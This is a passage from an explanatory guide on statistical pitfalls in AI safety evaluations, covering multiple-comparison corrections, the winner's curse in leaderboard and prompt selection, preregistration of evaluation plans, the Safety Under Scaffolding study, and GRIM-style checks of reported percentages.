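
| Category | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.004 | 0.0083 ✓ | 0.0083 ✓ | 0.0083 ✓ |
| Hacking | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 ✓ | 0.0167 ✓ |
| Fraud | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 ✓ |
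| Stalking | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 ✓ |
| Drugs | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Harassment | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five of the six results are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, Holm two and Bonferroni one. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, compared the methods on data with known, planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of the effects it flagged were real.

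The outcome also depends on which tests belong to the family. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of prompts for writing data-analysis code, declares 252 comparisons as its main family and treats its other questions as separate families. A developer who can choose the families after seeing the results can keep a favourable finding significant by putting it in a small one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a worse version of this problem, in which researchers choose the measure, cutoff and subset after looking at the data. They have then in effect run far more tests than they report, so correcting for the reported number is not enough. Preregistration is the usual remedy.

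### Correcting away a warning

All five significant results in the table warn that Model X may be more dangerous than its predecessor, and only one remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. In drug trials, corrections help keep useless drugs off the market, but in a safety evaluation a missed danger may lead to deaths, while a false alarm may waste only some staff time.

A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real increase at the 5% level has only a 41% chance after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, and a 25% chance after a correction for 100. A developer could therefore hide a real problem by adding tests on which nobody expects a difference.

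But false alarms also cause problems. A hundred uncorrected comparisons between a new model and an equally safe predecessor would produce about five significant differences. A team that investigates a few of these at every release may stop taking them seriously. About half of the five would favour the new model, and the team could announce those as improvements.

For tests that are easy to rerun, developers should probably flag every warning that appears before correction and repeat the flagged tests on new items. In the example, the developer would write new requests for five categories, and a Bonferroni limit of 1% for each would then be practical. Developers should correct for multiple comparisons from the start when a claim favors the new model.

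A trial with people is much harder to repeat. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only the cell culture result was significant, with a p-value of 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for the five tasks would lower the threshold to 0.01, so the result would no longer be significant. It is still a warning, though an unconfirmed one, and deserves another trial.

A developer does not need to correct for multiple comparisons when it claims that Model X is not worse than Model W by more than a set margin in *any* of the six categories. The claim requires passing all six equivalence tests, so adding tests makes a false claim harder to support.

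### The lowest of ten runs

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Something similar happens when a developer reports the best of several scores. If *k* independent scores share a true value μ and a standard error σ, and their errors follow a bell curve, the highest score is on average:

E[max] = μ + σ*c*ₖ, where *c*ₖ = *k* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ d*x*

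Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. The multiplier *c*ₖ is 0.56 for two scores, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. On average, the lowest score is as far below μ as the highest is above it.

Suppose Model W's true compliance rate is 4%, and the developer tests it ten times, each time on a new random sample of 200 requests. The standard error is 1.39 percentage points, so the formula gives an expected lowest rate of 4 − 1.54 × 1.39, or 1.9%. An exact binomial calculation gives 2.0%. About a third of the time, the lowest rate would be 1.5% or less. The developer could then publish Model X's result for Model W without having changed the model.

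Runs that share their luck reduce the effect. If all ten use the same 200 requests and these happen to be easy to refuse, every rate is too low, but choosing among them adds nothing to that error. Selection can exploit only the differences between runs. If any two runs' errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

E[max] = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) *c*ₖ

With a correlation of 0.75, the distance halves, and the lowest of Model W's ten rates would average about 2.9%.

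If the developer chooses among different model versions, part of the gain is real, because the version with the best score is probably better than average. The winner's curse is only the part of the gain that would disappear in a new test.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention when they reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. They found that a company was free to publish only the score of the variant it preferred. To see how much luck alone could change a score, they entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

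The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less convincing. The paper's summary of findings says that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers chose this variation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

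LMArena also replies, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlap. But a company that keeps the higher of two equivalent scores still benefits from the noise those intervals measure. With intervals of about ±21 points, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 21 points too high.

LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, which gradually reduces the effect of luck on its original score. LMArena said it would mark a company's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Scores in system cards aren't corrected this way, because nobody adds new data after publication.

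### Estimating the luck in a top score

If a leaderboard publishes results for each task, outsiders can estimate how much luck inflates its top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, allowing repeats. For a test with 500 tasks, the sample has 268.
2. Rank all the models on this sample, and record how far the winner's score on it exceeds the same model's score on the full test.
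3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by the square root of 268/500, because scores on the full test are less noisy, and subtract the result from the published top score.

The samples contain fewer tasks than the full test because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the full test has, can fail when models are nearly tied.

Correcting for luck lowers the top score among the 173 models ranked on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. Thirteen models score close enough to the top to form a leading group. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of luck. This comparison is rough because it applies the luck estimated for the current leaders to earlier records.

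Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The largest correction was on a test with only 50 tasks. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on one half of the tasks and scored it on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. It assumes that the leaderboard includes every model tested, and it may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

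### Tuned prompts

A developer can also create a winner's curse with a single model by trying many prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies software that searches for the best prompt. Its method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts once the search ends, then makes ten random splits of a separate pool of questions. In each split, one half determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other half supplies the scores.

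In tests on maths and law questions with 11 open models, picking the best prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value. This method could also reverse the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. For maths prompts found by random search, it was right in 21 of 44 cases, while SIREN was right in 42.

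These figures exaggerate the winner's curse. The reference value is a weighted average over the whole shortlist, and the weights barely favour better prompts. A prompt with 40% accuracy counts only about 1.1 times as much as one with 30%, so the gap includes the best prompt's real advantage over an average one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects different reporting rules. They also picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for picking and scoring, and this difference is a better estimate of the luck.

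The same precaution would help a developer that adjusts a system prompt until its model complies with fewer harmful requests. The developer should measure the final compliance rate on requests it did not use for the adjustment.

### Hidden variants

Outsiders can't apply these corrections when a company keeps the losing variants secret. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many secret variants a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing.

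Let *M* be the lead of a company's best variant over a fixed competitor, and suppose that none of its *k* variants is truly better than that competitor. In the least favourable case, where all are equally good, the chance of a lead above *m* is:

P(*M* > *m*) = E[ 1 − Φ( (*m* − *G*) / √(1 − ρ) )ᵏ ]

*G* is the luck that all the variants share, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. For a given *G*, Φ is the chance that one variant's lead stays below *m*, and its *k*-th power is the chance that all *k* leads do. E averages over the possible values of *G*.

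Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large number of them may be equivalent to only a few independent ones. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They compared each model's score with that of the model ranked just below it, and 391 of the 394 leads were not significant on an ordinary test, even before allowing for hidden variants. The top model's lead was significant. If the scores of any two variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would remain convincing with up to 17 variants, or up to eight after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. With 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for that uncertainty. They do not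 claim that the company tested any hidden variants.

The correlation is hard to estimate even with full access. In one family of five models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.90 across individual answers but 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score gives two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one contributed 91% of the noise. When they resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Readers would not have to guess the correlation if developers published the scores of every variant they considered.

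### Evaluations that stay unpublished

Researchers can publish selectively by leaving out outcomes or whole studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives as examples a study that measures eight outcomes and reports only the two significant ones, and a team that runs three trials and publishes only the favourable one. McCaslin and colleagues add the example of a developer that publishes only results with safeguards switched on.

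Readers can make a crude check by applying the Bonferroni correction in reverse. Dividing 0.05 by a reported p-value gives the largest number of comparisons at which the result would still be significant. An improvement with a p-value of 0.01 passes this check only if the developer made no more than five comparisons, including any it did not report.

There is little evidence on how often developers hide results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their ability on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting, but this does not rule out a modest amount. The study concerns general ability, not safety.

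Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's figure with someone else's. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. On safety benchmarks, that party was usually not the developer. But system cards also rely on private tests that nobody else can run.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every submitted score permanently. A system card could come close to this by listing every evaluation the developer ran on the model and giving a reason for each missing result. If a result is too sensitive to publish, the list could still name the general subject of the test.

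### When the maximum is cautious

Reporting the highest score is cautious when a test measures a dangerous skill. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 5 on several snapshots saved during training and on a helpful-only version. It published the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum ability. Because of luck, this score slightly overstates the ability of the snapshot that achieved it. But an attacker may find better prompts or tools than the testers did, so even the highest score may understate what the model can do. Reed and colleagues likewise treat such results as a lower bound.

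The highest of several scores overstates product quality, because it includes luck and customers may not get the setup that produced it. Anthropic's headline score for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web search test, was the best from several single-agent configurations. When Anthropic corrected that score, it rechecked only the winning configuration.

On tests of harmful behaviour, the lowest rate makes a model look best. In the example with ten runs, Model W's lowest rate averages 2% and its highest about 6%, so a developer could make the same model look three times safer by reporting the lowest rate instead of the highest. A single note about maximum scores, such as OpenAI's, therefore can't cover every kind of test.

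Reporting a model's highest score across snapshots is cautious, but it can distort comparisons between models. If two models are equally skilled and each snapshot's score has an independent standard error of three points, the best of ten snapshots will beat the best of two by about three points on average. If the older model had ten snapshots and the newer one had two, this gap would hide a real three-point increase in dangerous skill.

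| Claim | Main figure | Details to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Highest score in any setting or version | Every setting and version tried, with its score; effort spent on elicitation |
| The model rarely does harm | Average rate over all runs of the released version, and the highest rate in any setting | Number of runs and settings; the rate in each; any settings left out |
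| The product works well | Score of the chosen setup on items that played no part in choosing it | Number of setups tried; how the developer chose one; whether customers can use it |
| The new model is better, worse or no different | Difference between the models after the same number of attempts | All outcomes compared, the family they belong to, and p-values before and after correction |

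## Preregistering an evaluation

Readers can correct for multiple comparisons only if they know which comparisons the researchers planned. Researchers can show this by preregistering a study, which means filing a dated, public record of its questions, methods and decision rules before they have any results. Most of the evidence that preregistration makes a difference comes from medicine.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From about 2000, researchers had to register their main outcome publicly, and only 2 of the next 25 trials (8%) found a benefit on it. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on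 some other measure of heart health, and without registration the researchers could have presented those twelve as successes.

Other changes may have contributed to the fall. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same period, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes.

Registration also fails if nobody checks it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) spent six weeks comparing every new trial in five leading medical journals with its registration or protocol. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction, but the journals published only 23 of those letters. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, and their editors and reviewers could have made the same comparison.

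### What an evaluation plan must fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust, knowingly or not, until they get the result they expected. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a recently seen number influence an estimate. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Some combinations produced a stronger effect than people usually show, some produced none, and some produced the opposite effect. The spread is somewhat exaggerated because each combination used a single question, whereas a real study would average over several.

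A plan for a safety evaluation should settle at least the nine points below. Several examples come from two registered studies, Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026).

- Items: the full list, or the rule for drawing them. For Model X, this would be a random draw of 212 from the 240 eligible requests.
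- Model version: the exact identifier and the dates of access, or a rule for choosing the version. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.
- Prompts: the exact wording and layout. Thomas and colleagues asked models to identify AI-written peer reviews among 100 that people had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged none when it saw them one at a time and 13 when it saw them in batches of ten.
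- Scaffold: the tools, the number of steps and the limit on output. Gringras registered a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for answers produced with a scaffold, but ran the study with 1,024 by mistake. Of the 625 empty answers that the study excluded, 519 had hit the limit.
- Grader: the code or marking scheme, including how it finds the answer in a long response. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering. When Gringras took the last answer it gave instead of the first, its accuracy on a bias test rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.
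- Number of runs: how many, and when to stop. A team that checks for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success has about a 14% chance of a false positive, not 5%.
- Exclusions: what happens to crashes, refusals and unreadable answers. In Gringras's multiple-choice tests, one scaffold lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 percentage points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out.
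- Main outcome: the one figure on which the conclusion will rest, and the method for calculating its interval.
- Release rule: the result that would change the decision to release the model.

The last point is the most specific to safety evaluations and the easiest to adjust afterwards. The 95% interval for Model X's compliance rate runs from 0.3% to 4.3%. If the developer had promised to delay the release if the upper limit exceeded 4%, it would have to delay. A threshold of 5% would let the release go ahead, and a developer that had already seen the 4.3% could easily find reasons to prefer 5%. STREAM asks developers to state what would have overturned their conclusion, which none of the three cards from spring 2025 did.

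### Templates

Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments with AI agents, such as tests of how they negotiate, covers nearly all of the points above in detail. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. This disclosure is particularly useful for AI because a researcher can try fifteen prompts in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. The template's decision rule concerns how to interpret a statistical result, so a developer would have to add its own rule about release.

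Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a broader procedure that covers an evaluation from its purpose to its final report. It has six phases:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and what it will measure.
2. Choose the methods and the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it, publicly or privately.
4. Run pilots, then collect and clean the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and examine any surprises.
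6. Draw conclusions, decide what to do next, and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The final report is this protocol's main strength, because it includes the comparison that medical journals often neglected. The protocol also lets developers share a sensitive plan with a review board or another trusted party instead of the public. Its main weakness for safety evaluations is that the deployment decision comes in the sixth phase, after everyone has seen the results. A developer could fix this by writing the release rule into the plan.

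It is unclear how well the procedure works in practice. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the project's summary page, lists six worked examples, including an attempt to find prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. In five of these, Carro and colleagues applied the protocol retroactively to published studies, and the sixth is hypothetical.

NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 is narrower and covers only automated benchmark tests of language models. It recommends practices but does not provide a registry for filing plans. Gringras notes that the draft does not require developers to test safety in more than one answer format or with scaffolds. A developer could use the draft to design a benchmark test, Vaccaro's template to record the settings, and PREP-Eval's last phase to account for any changes.

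### Registering a test for the next model

Preregistration is convincing in a drug trial partly because the patients have not yet taken the drug when the trial is registered. But once a language model is released, a researcher can run the whole study, register it the next day and run it again. Outsiders would see only that the registration came before the published data.

Thomas and colleagues solve this by registering a test for a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher develops the method on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future model will count. The first eligible model released afterwards provides the official result. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, so it might name the companies whose models count, exclude small or specialised models, and specify what happens if too many of a model's answers are unreadable.

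To test the idea, they used two tasks with no real effect to find. One was the search for AI-written reviews. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so a researcher whose model picked it more often than that could falsely claim that a diet had worked. They tried 11 setups on 20 models and counted a false finding if a model flagged at least 3% of the reviews or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

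Of the false findings, 17 of the 23 on reviews and 32 of the 44 on diaries disappeared with the next model. Thomas and colleagues had registered the study themselves, and when the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out, six of the seven false findings from the previous model disappeared. Genuine effects they had planted in the diary data survived the change of model about as often as they survived a second test of the same model.

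Much of this success probably came from simply running a second test, rather than from using a new model. On the diary task, 24% of all usable results crossed the 53% line, and a setup that had crossed it once crossed it again with the next model 27% of the time. We would expect such similar rates if most of the false findings were luck. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, 53 or more heads come up 31% of the time. Testing the same model on new diaries would have exposed these lucky results. On reviews, 12% of all results crossed the line, but 26% of the false findings carried over to the next model. Some setups therefore seem to have caused false findings in more than one model, and waiting for a new model is a weaker defence against those.

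In the study, a researcher starting on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. AI developers don't have to wait, because their next release is the model they plan to test. They could publish the plan before training ends and specify which saved version of the model will supply the official result. Otherwise they could test several versions and choose the official one afterward.

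### Publishing a hash of the plan

Some plans contain details that developers can't publish, such as questions about making weapons. One solution is to post a cryptographic hash of the plan before testing and release the plan later. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the plan gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan with the same hash. Once the plan is released, anyone can run the program on it and check that the hashes match.

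A match proves that the file is the one the developer hashed. It does not prove that:

- The developer hashed it before testing. The posting date shows when the plan existed, but the developer may already have seen results.
- It was the only plan. A developer could hash ten plans with ten different release rules and reveal whichever one the model passes.
- The plan was any good, or the developer followed it. A vague plan is still vague after hashing.
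- The developer will ever reveal it. If the results are embarrassing, the hash may just sit there.

A public, numbered list of all hashes, with a deadline for revealing each plan, would help with the second and fourth problems. If outsiders can guess most of a short plan, they can hash their guesses until one matches, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Removing even one sensitive sentence changes the hash, so the developer should hash the public and secret parts separately.

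Giving the plan to an independent evaluator is better where possible, because the evaluator can read it immediately and object to a weak release rule. The date the evaluator first got access to the model is also useful evidence that the developer lacks.

### Safety Under Scaffolding

Gringras registered a study of whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. It covered six models from early 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 2,617 items came from four tests, which measured social bias, belief in common misconceptions, refusal of harmless and harmful requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds:

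- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- Multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first copy may revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

The study collected 62,808 answers. It excluded 2,696, mostly because the wrong Gemini model had replied, and scored the other 60,112. The plan set an equivalence margin of two percentage points in either direction, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model.

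Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. With the ReAct and multi-agent setups, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant but well within the margin. With map-reduce, it fell by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The two small averages combine larger changes that partly cancel out. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias test by 7.6 points and raised them on the misconceptions test by 4.1. Of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test, only four met the two-point margin. Effects also differed between models. With map-reduce, resistance to sycophancy fell 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4. A developer that registered only the average as its main outcome could truthfully report "no meaningful change" for a scaffold that made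 its own model noticeably worse on one test.

Most of the items were multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras reran 200 items with the options restored, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the missing options, and it may be weak evidence of how the models would behave with an ordinary request.

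In a follow-up experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open questions. The models scored higher on open questions in the three safety tests included, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for misconceptions and 19.6 for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower in a general knowledge test. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open ones. Code marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open ones, so the marking may explain some of the gap. Gringras fixed the design before collecting data but labels the experiment exploratory.

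#### What happened to the plan

The paper lists nine departures from the registration, four of which Gringras later reversed. One reversal changed how refusals were judged. The plan called for a language model to judge them, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword search. Returning to the registered judge substantially changed four of five exploratory findings. For example, in one comparison for DeepSeek, the keyword search had shown a drop of 14.2 points, while the language model judge showed a rise of 3.6 points.

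Five departures remain, including a sixth model, a different statistical method and the accidental output limit. Gringras also registered a second experiment that was supposed to use new items, but all 600 of its items were already in the main study. Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests and presents the results as purely descriptive. The paper discloses all of this, unlike most trials in the COMPare audit, so readers can judge it.

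The plan also contained a mistake that following it strictly would not have fixed. Gringras had registered 500 items as a test of sycophancy, but they were factual questions about AI models, such as whether a model uses a particular component. After using these items in early data collection, Gringras replaced them, in an addendum to the registration, with questions on which the user states an opinion. Gringras kept the old items as a comparison test with no safety content.

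Replacing items after data collection has begun would normally be suspicious, but here readers can easily check the reason by reading the items, and the change made little difference to the overall result. Map-reduce lowered the average score on the old items by 0.8 points and raised it on the new items by 0.4. However, the contrast between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, one of the paper's most striking findings, comes entirely from the new items.

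#### The specification curve

Even in a detailed plan, researchers choose one analysis where others would have been reasonable. In a specification curve, they recompute the result under many defensible analyses and plot the results in order of size. If nearly all the results agree, the conclusion does not depend on which analysis they chose.

Gringras listed 29 choices in advance. With only two options for each, they would allow more than 500 million analyses. The registration promised about 1,000 to 2,000, but the paper reports far fewer. The main curve varies three choices:

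| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Tests | All four; without sycophancy; without refusals |
| Models | All six; without Opus 4.6; without DeepSeek |
| Unreadable answers | Count as unsafe; leave out |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. Multi-agent had a significant effect in 15 analyses and ReAct in 12, so a researcher could have determined whether ReAct's effect was significant by choosing which analysis to report.

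A wider, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 analyses, of which 256 include map-reduce. In 233 of those 256 (91%), map-reduce significantly lowered safety. For multi-agent, about 74% of the curve's analyses show a significant improvement in safety, although the registered analysis found a slight decline. The finding that map-reduce lowers safety is therefore fairly robust, but the sign of the small multi-agent effect depends on the analysis.

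A specification curve can't detect an error that all its analyses share. In a side experiment with commercial scaffolds, a faulty marking program sometimes read the word "I" as an answer letter. This inflated the gap between two scaffolds to 48 points, and fixing the program reduced it to 15. Gringras found the error, which the specification curve had not revealed, by reading the models' answers.

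Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, which could have subtly favoured it. Excluding that model reduces the fall under map-reduce to 5.6 points.

### Company safety frameworks as preregistration

Before Anthropic tests a new model, its public, dated Responsible Scaling Policy already sets out the required safeguards, so the policy partly serves as a preregistration. If a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic can't easily claim afterwards that such a capability needs no special safeguards.

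Definitions like CB-1 describe what a model could help people do, but don't specify which tests will show it, how many runs those tests need or how to weigh conflicting results. Numerical thresholds for individual tests come closer to a full plan, but they count as preregistered only if the company published them before it had the scores. A threshold first published alongside its score may have been chosen honestly, but readers have to take that on trust, whereas they can check the date of one carried over unchanged from an earlier system card.

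The verdict on CB-2 rested partly on Mythos 5.1's poor strategic judgement, but the policy did not fix in advance how poor that judgement had to be. This left the company a lot of freedom in reaching the verdict. The company could have described tasks that would show good judgement and said how many a model must fail before it counts as falling short.

Companies can also revise their own frameworks. By May 2026 Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3. Revisions are sensible as knowledge improves, but a company that changes a threshold shortly before a release is doing something close to the outcome switching that COMPare found. Companies should keep old versions public and state which one applied when testing began, so that readers can tell the difference.

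### Deadlines, red-teaming and changing models

Developers can write most of the plan before the model is finished and reuse it for several releases with small changes, so a short gap between finishing a model and releasing it need not prevent preregistration. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration partly to speed up its evaluations. Testers who have to drop half the runs to meet a deadline can still do so and report the change.

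Vaccaro also discusses an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, that preregistration makes little sense for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run them again. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments also make it easy to try hundreds of versions and publish one. Sharing the code lets others repeat the published version but does not reveal the rest. Vaccaro's reply seems right, and the argument for preregistration is even stronger for safety tests that outsiders can't repeat because the model or the test items are secret.

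Red-teaming, in which testers improvise attacks to find weaknesses, is harder to preregister. They cannot specify attacks they have not invented yet, and a rigid script would make the testers less useful. They can still register the number of testers and hours, what counts as a successful attack, and when to stop. If they find a trick that works, they can then register a second test to measure how often it works on new requests, which gives readers a rate they can compare between models.

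Vaccaro's template also allows plans with branches. For example, testers might plan to switch to a preselected set of harder items if the model scores above 90% in a pilot. This is useful for capability tests, where a new model may be much better than expected.

A company may update the model during a study. Testers should state in the plan whether they will start again, analyse the two versions separately or stop. They also need to record which model answered each item, since a provider may switch models without telling them. Gringras could remove the 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model only because the records showed which model had produced them. Removing them left Gemini with no sycophancy score, so the study's average for that test covers five models instead of six.

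## Checking whether a reported percentage is possible

Few system cards have a registered plan to compare them with, but readers can still check the printed numbers. The simplest check is whether a percentage is possible given the stated number of items. If Model X received 200 requests, each request accounts for half a percentage point, so its compliance rate could be 1.5% or 2.0% but nothing in between.

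### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this idea into a method for checking psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Psychologists often report average answers on a scale of whole numbers, such as 1 to 7. The answers of 20 people add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05. It could be 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.47.

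The software guide scrutiny's *GRIM* applies the test to percentages too. A success rate is an average of ones and zeros, so the same logic holds. For a percentage *P* printed with *d* decimals and a test with *N* items:

1. Calculate *P* × *N* / 100.
2. Take the nearest whole numbers below and above the result (or the result itself, if it is whole). These are the candidates for *k*, the number of items counted.
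3. Calculate 100 × *k* / *N* for each candidate and round it to *d* decimals.
4. If a candidate gives *P*, the percentage is possible. If none does, no count out of *N* can produce it.

For Model X, 1.5 × 200 / 100 is exactly 3, so 1.5% is possible. If the reported figure were 1.7%, the same calculation would give 3.4. Three compliances out of 200 is 1.5% and four is 2.0%, so 1.7% is impossible.

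Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. They could use it on only 71, since it needs whole-number data and fairly small samples. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting problem. Readers can't tell whether the other 12 articles contained misprints or more serious problems.

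### How many errors it catches

A percentage with one decimal can take 1,001 values, from 0.0% to 100.0%. A test with *N* items, where *N* is less than 1,000, can produce only *N* + 1 of them. If a wrong figure were equally likely to be any of the 1,001 values, GRIM would detect it with probability 1 − (*N* + 1)/1001. The table gives this probability for several test sizes and for other numbers of decimals.

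| Items | Whole percentages | One decimal | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 58% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| 500 | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If a percentage is reported to one decimal place, the test rules out fewer and fewer values as *N* approaches 1,000. Reporting a second decimal place restores most of the test's ability to catch errors, although reporting the count would be simpler.

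Real errors are not random, and GRIM misses some kinds completely. If a tester miscounted Model X's three compliances as four, the card would list 2.0%, which passes. The test is much better at catching a wrong denominator, because that error affects every percentage in a table. Suppose a table lists ten rates between 10% and 90% as out of 500 items, but the testers scored only 480. Each rate has about an even chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is roughly one in 1,000.

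If a percentage reported to one decimal passes this check and the evaluation has fewer than 1,000 items, only one count matches it. The reader can recover that count and use it to calculate an exact confidence interval.

If a report leaves out *N*, this check can at best give a minimum for *N*. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra system card does not give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up. OpenAI's announcement listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models took the same test once and each item counted as right or wrong, the test had at least 189 items and could have had thousands. With 189 items, Astra would have hallucinated on 8 and Sol on 23.

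### Correct percentages that fail

GRIM assumes that every item counts equally, that each score is a whole number, and that the reader knows how many items there were. Evaluation reports often break these assumptions. If the card for Model X did say "1.7% of 200 requests", any of the following could explain it:

- Partial credit. The grader gave three harmful answers a full mark and a half-useful one 0.4, for a total of 3.4.
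- Weighting. Model X complied with 2 of 150 requests about weapons and 1 of 50 about hacking, or 1.3% and 2.0%. The developer averaged the two categories equally and got 1.7%.
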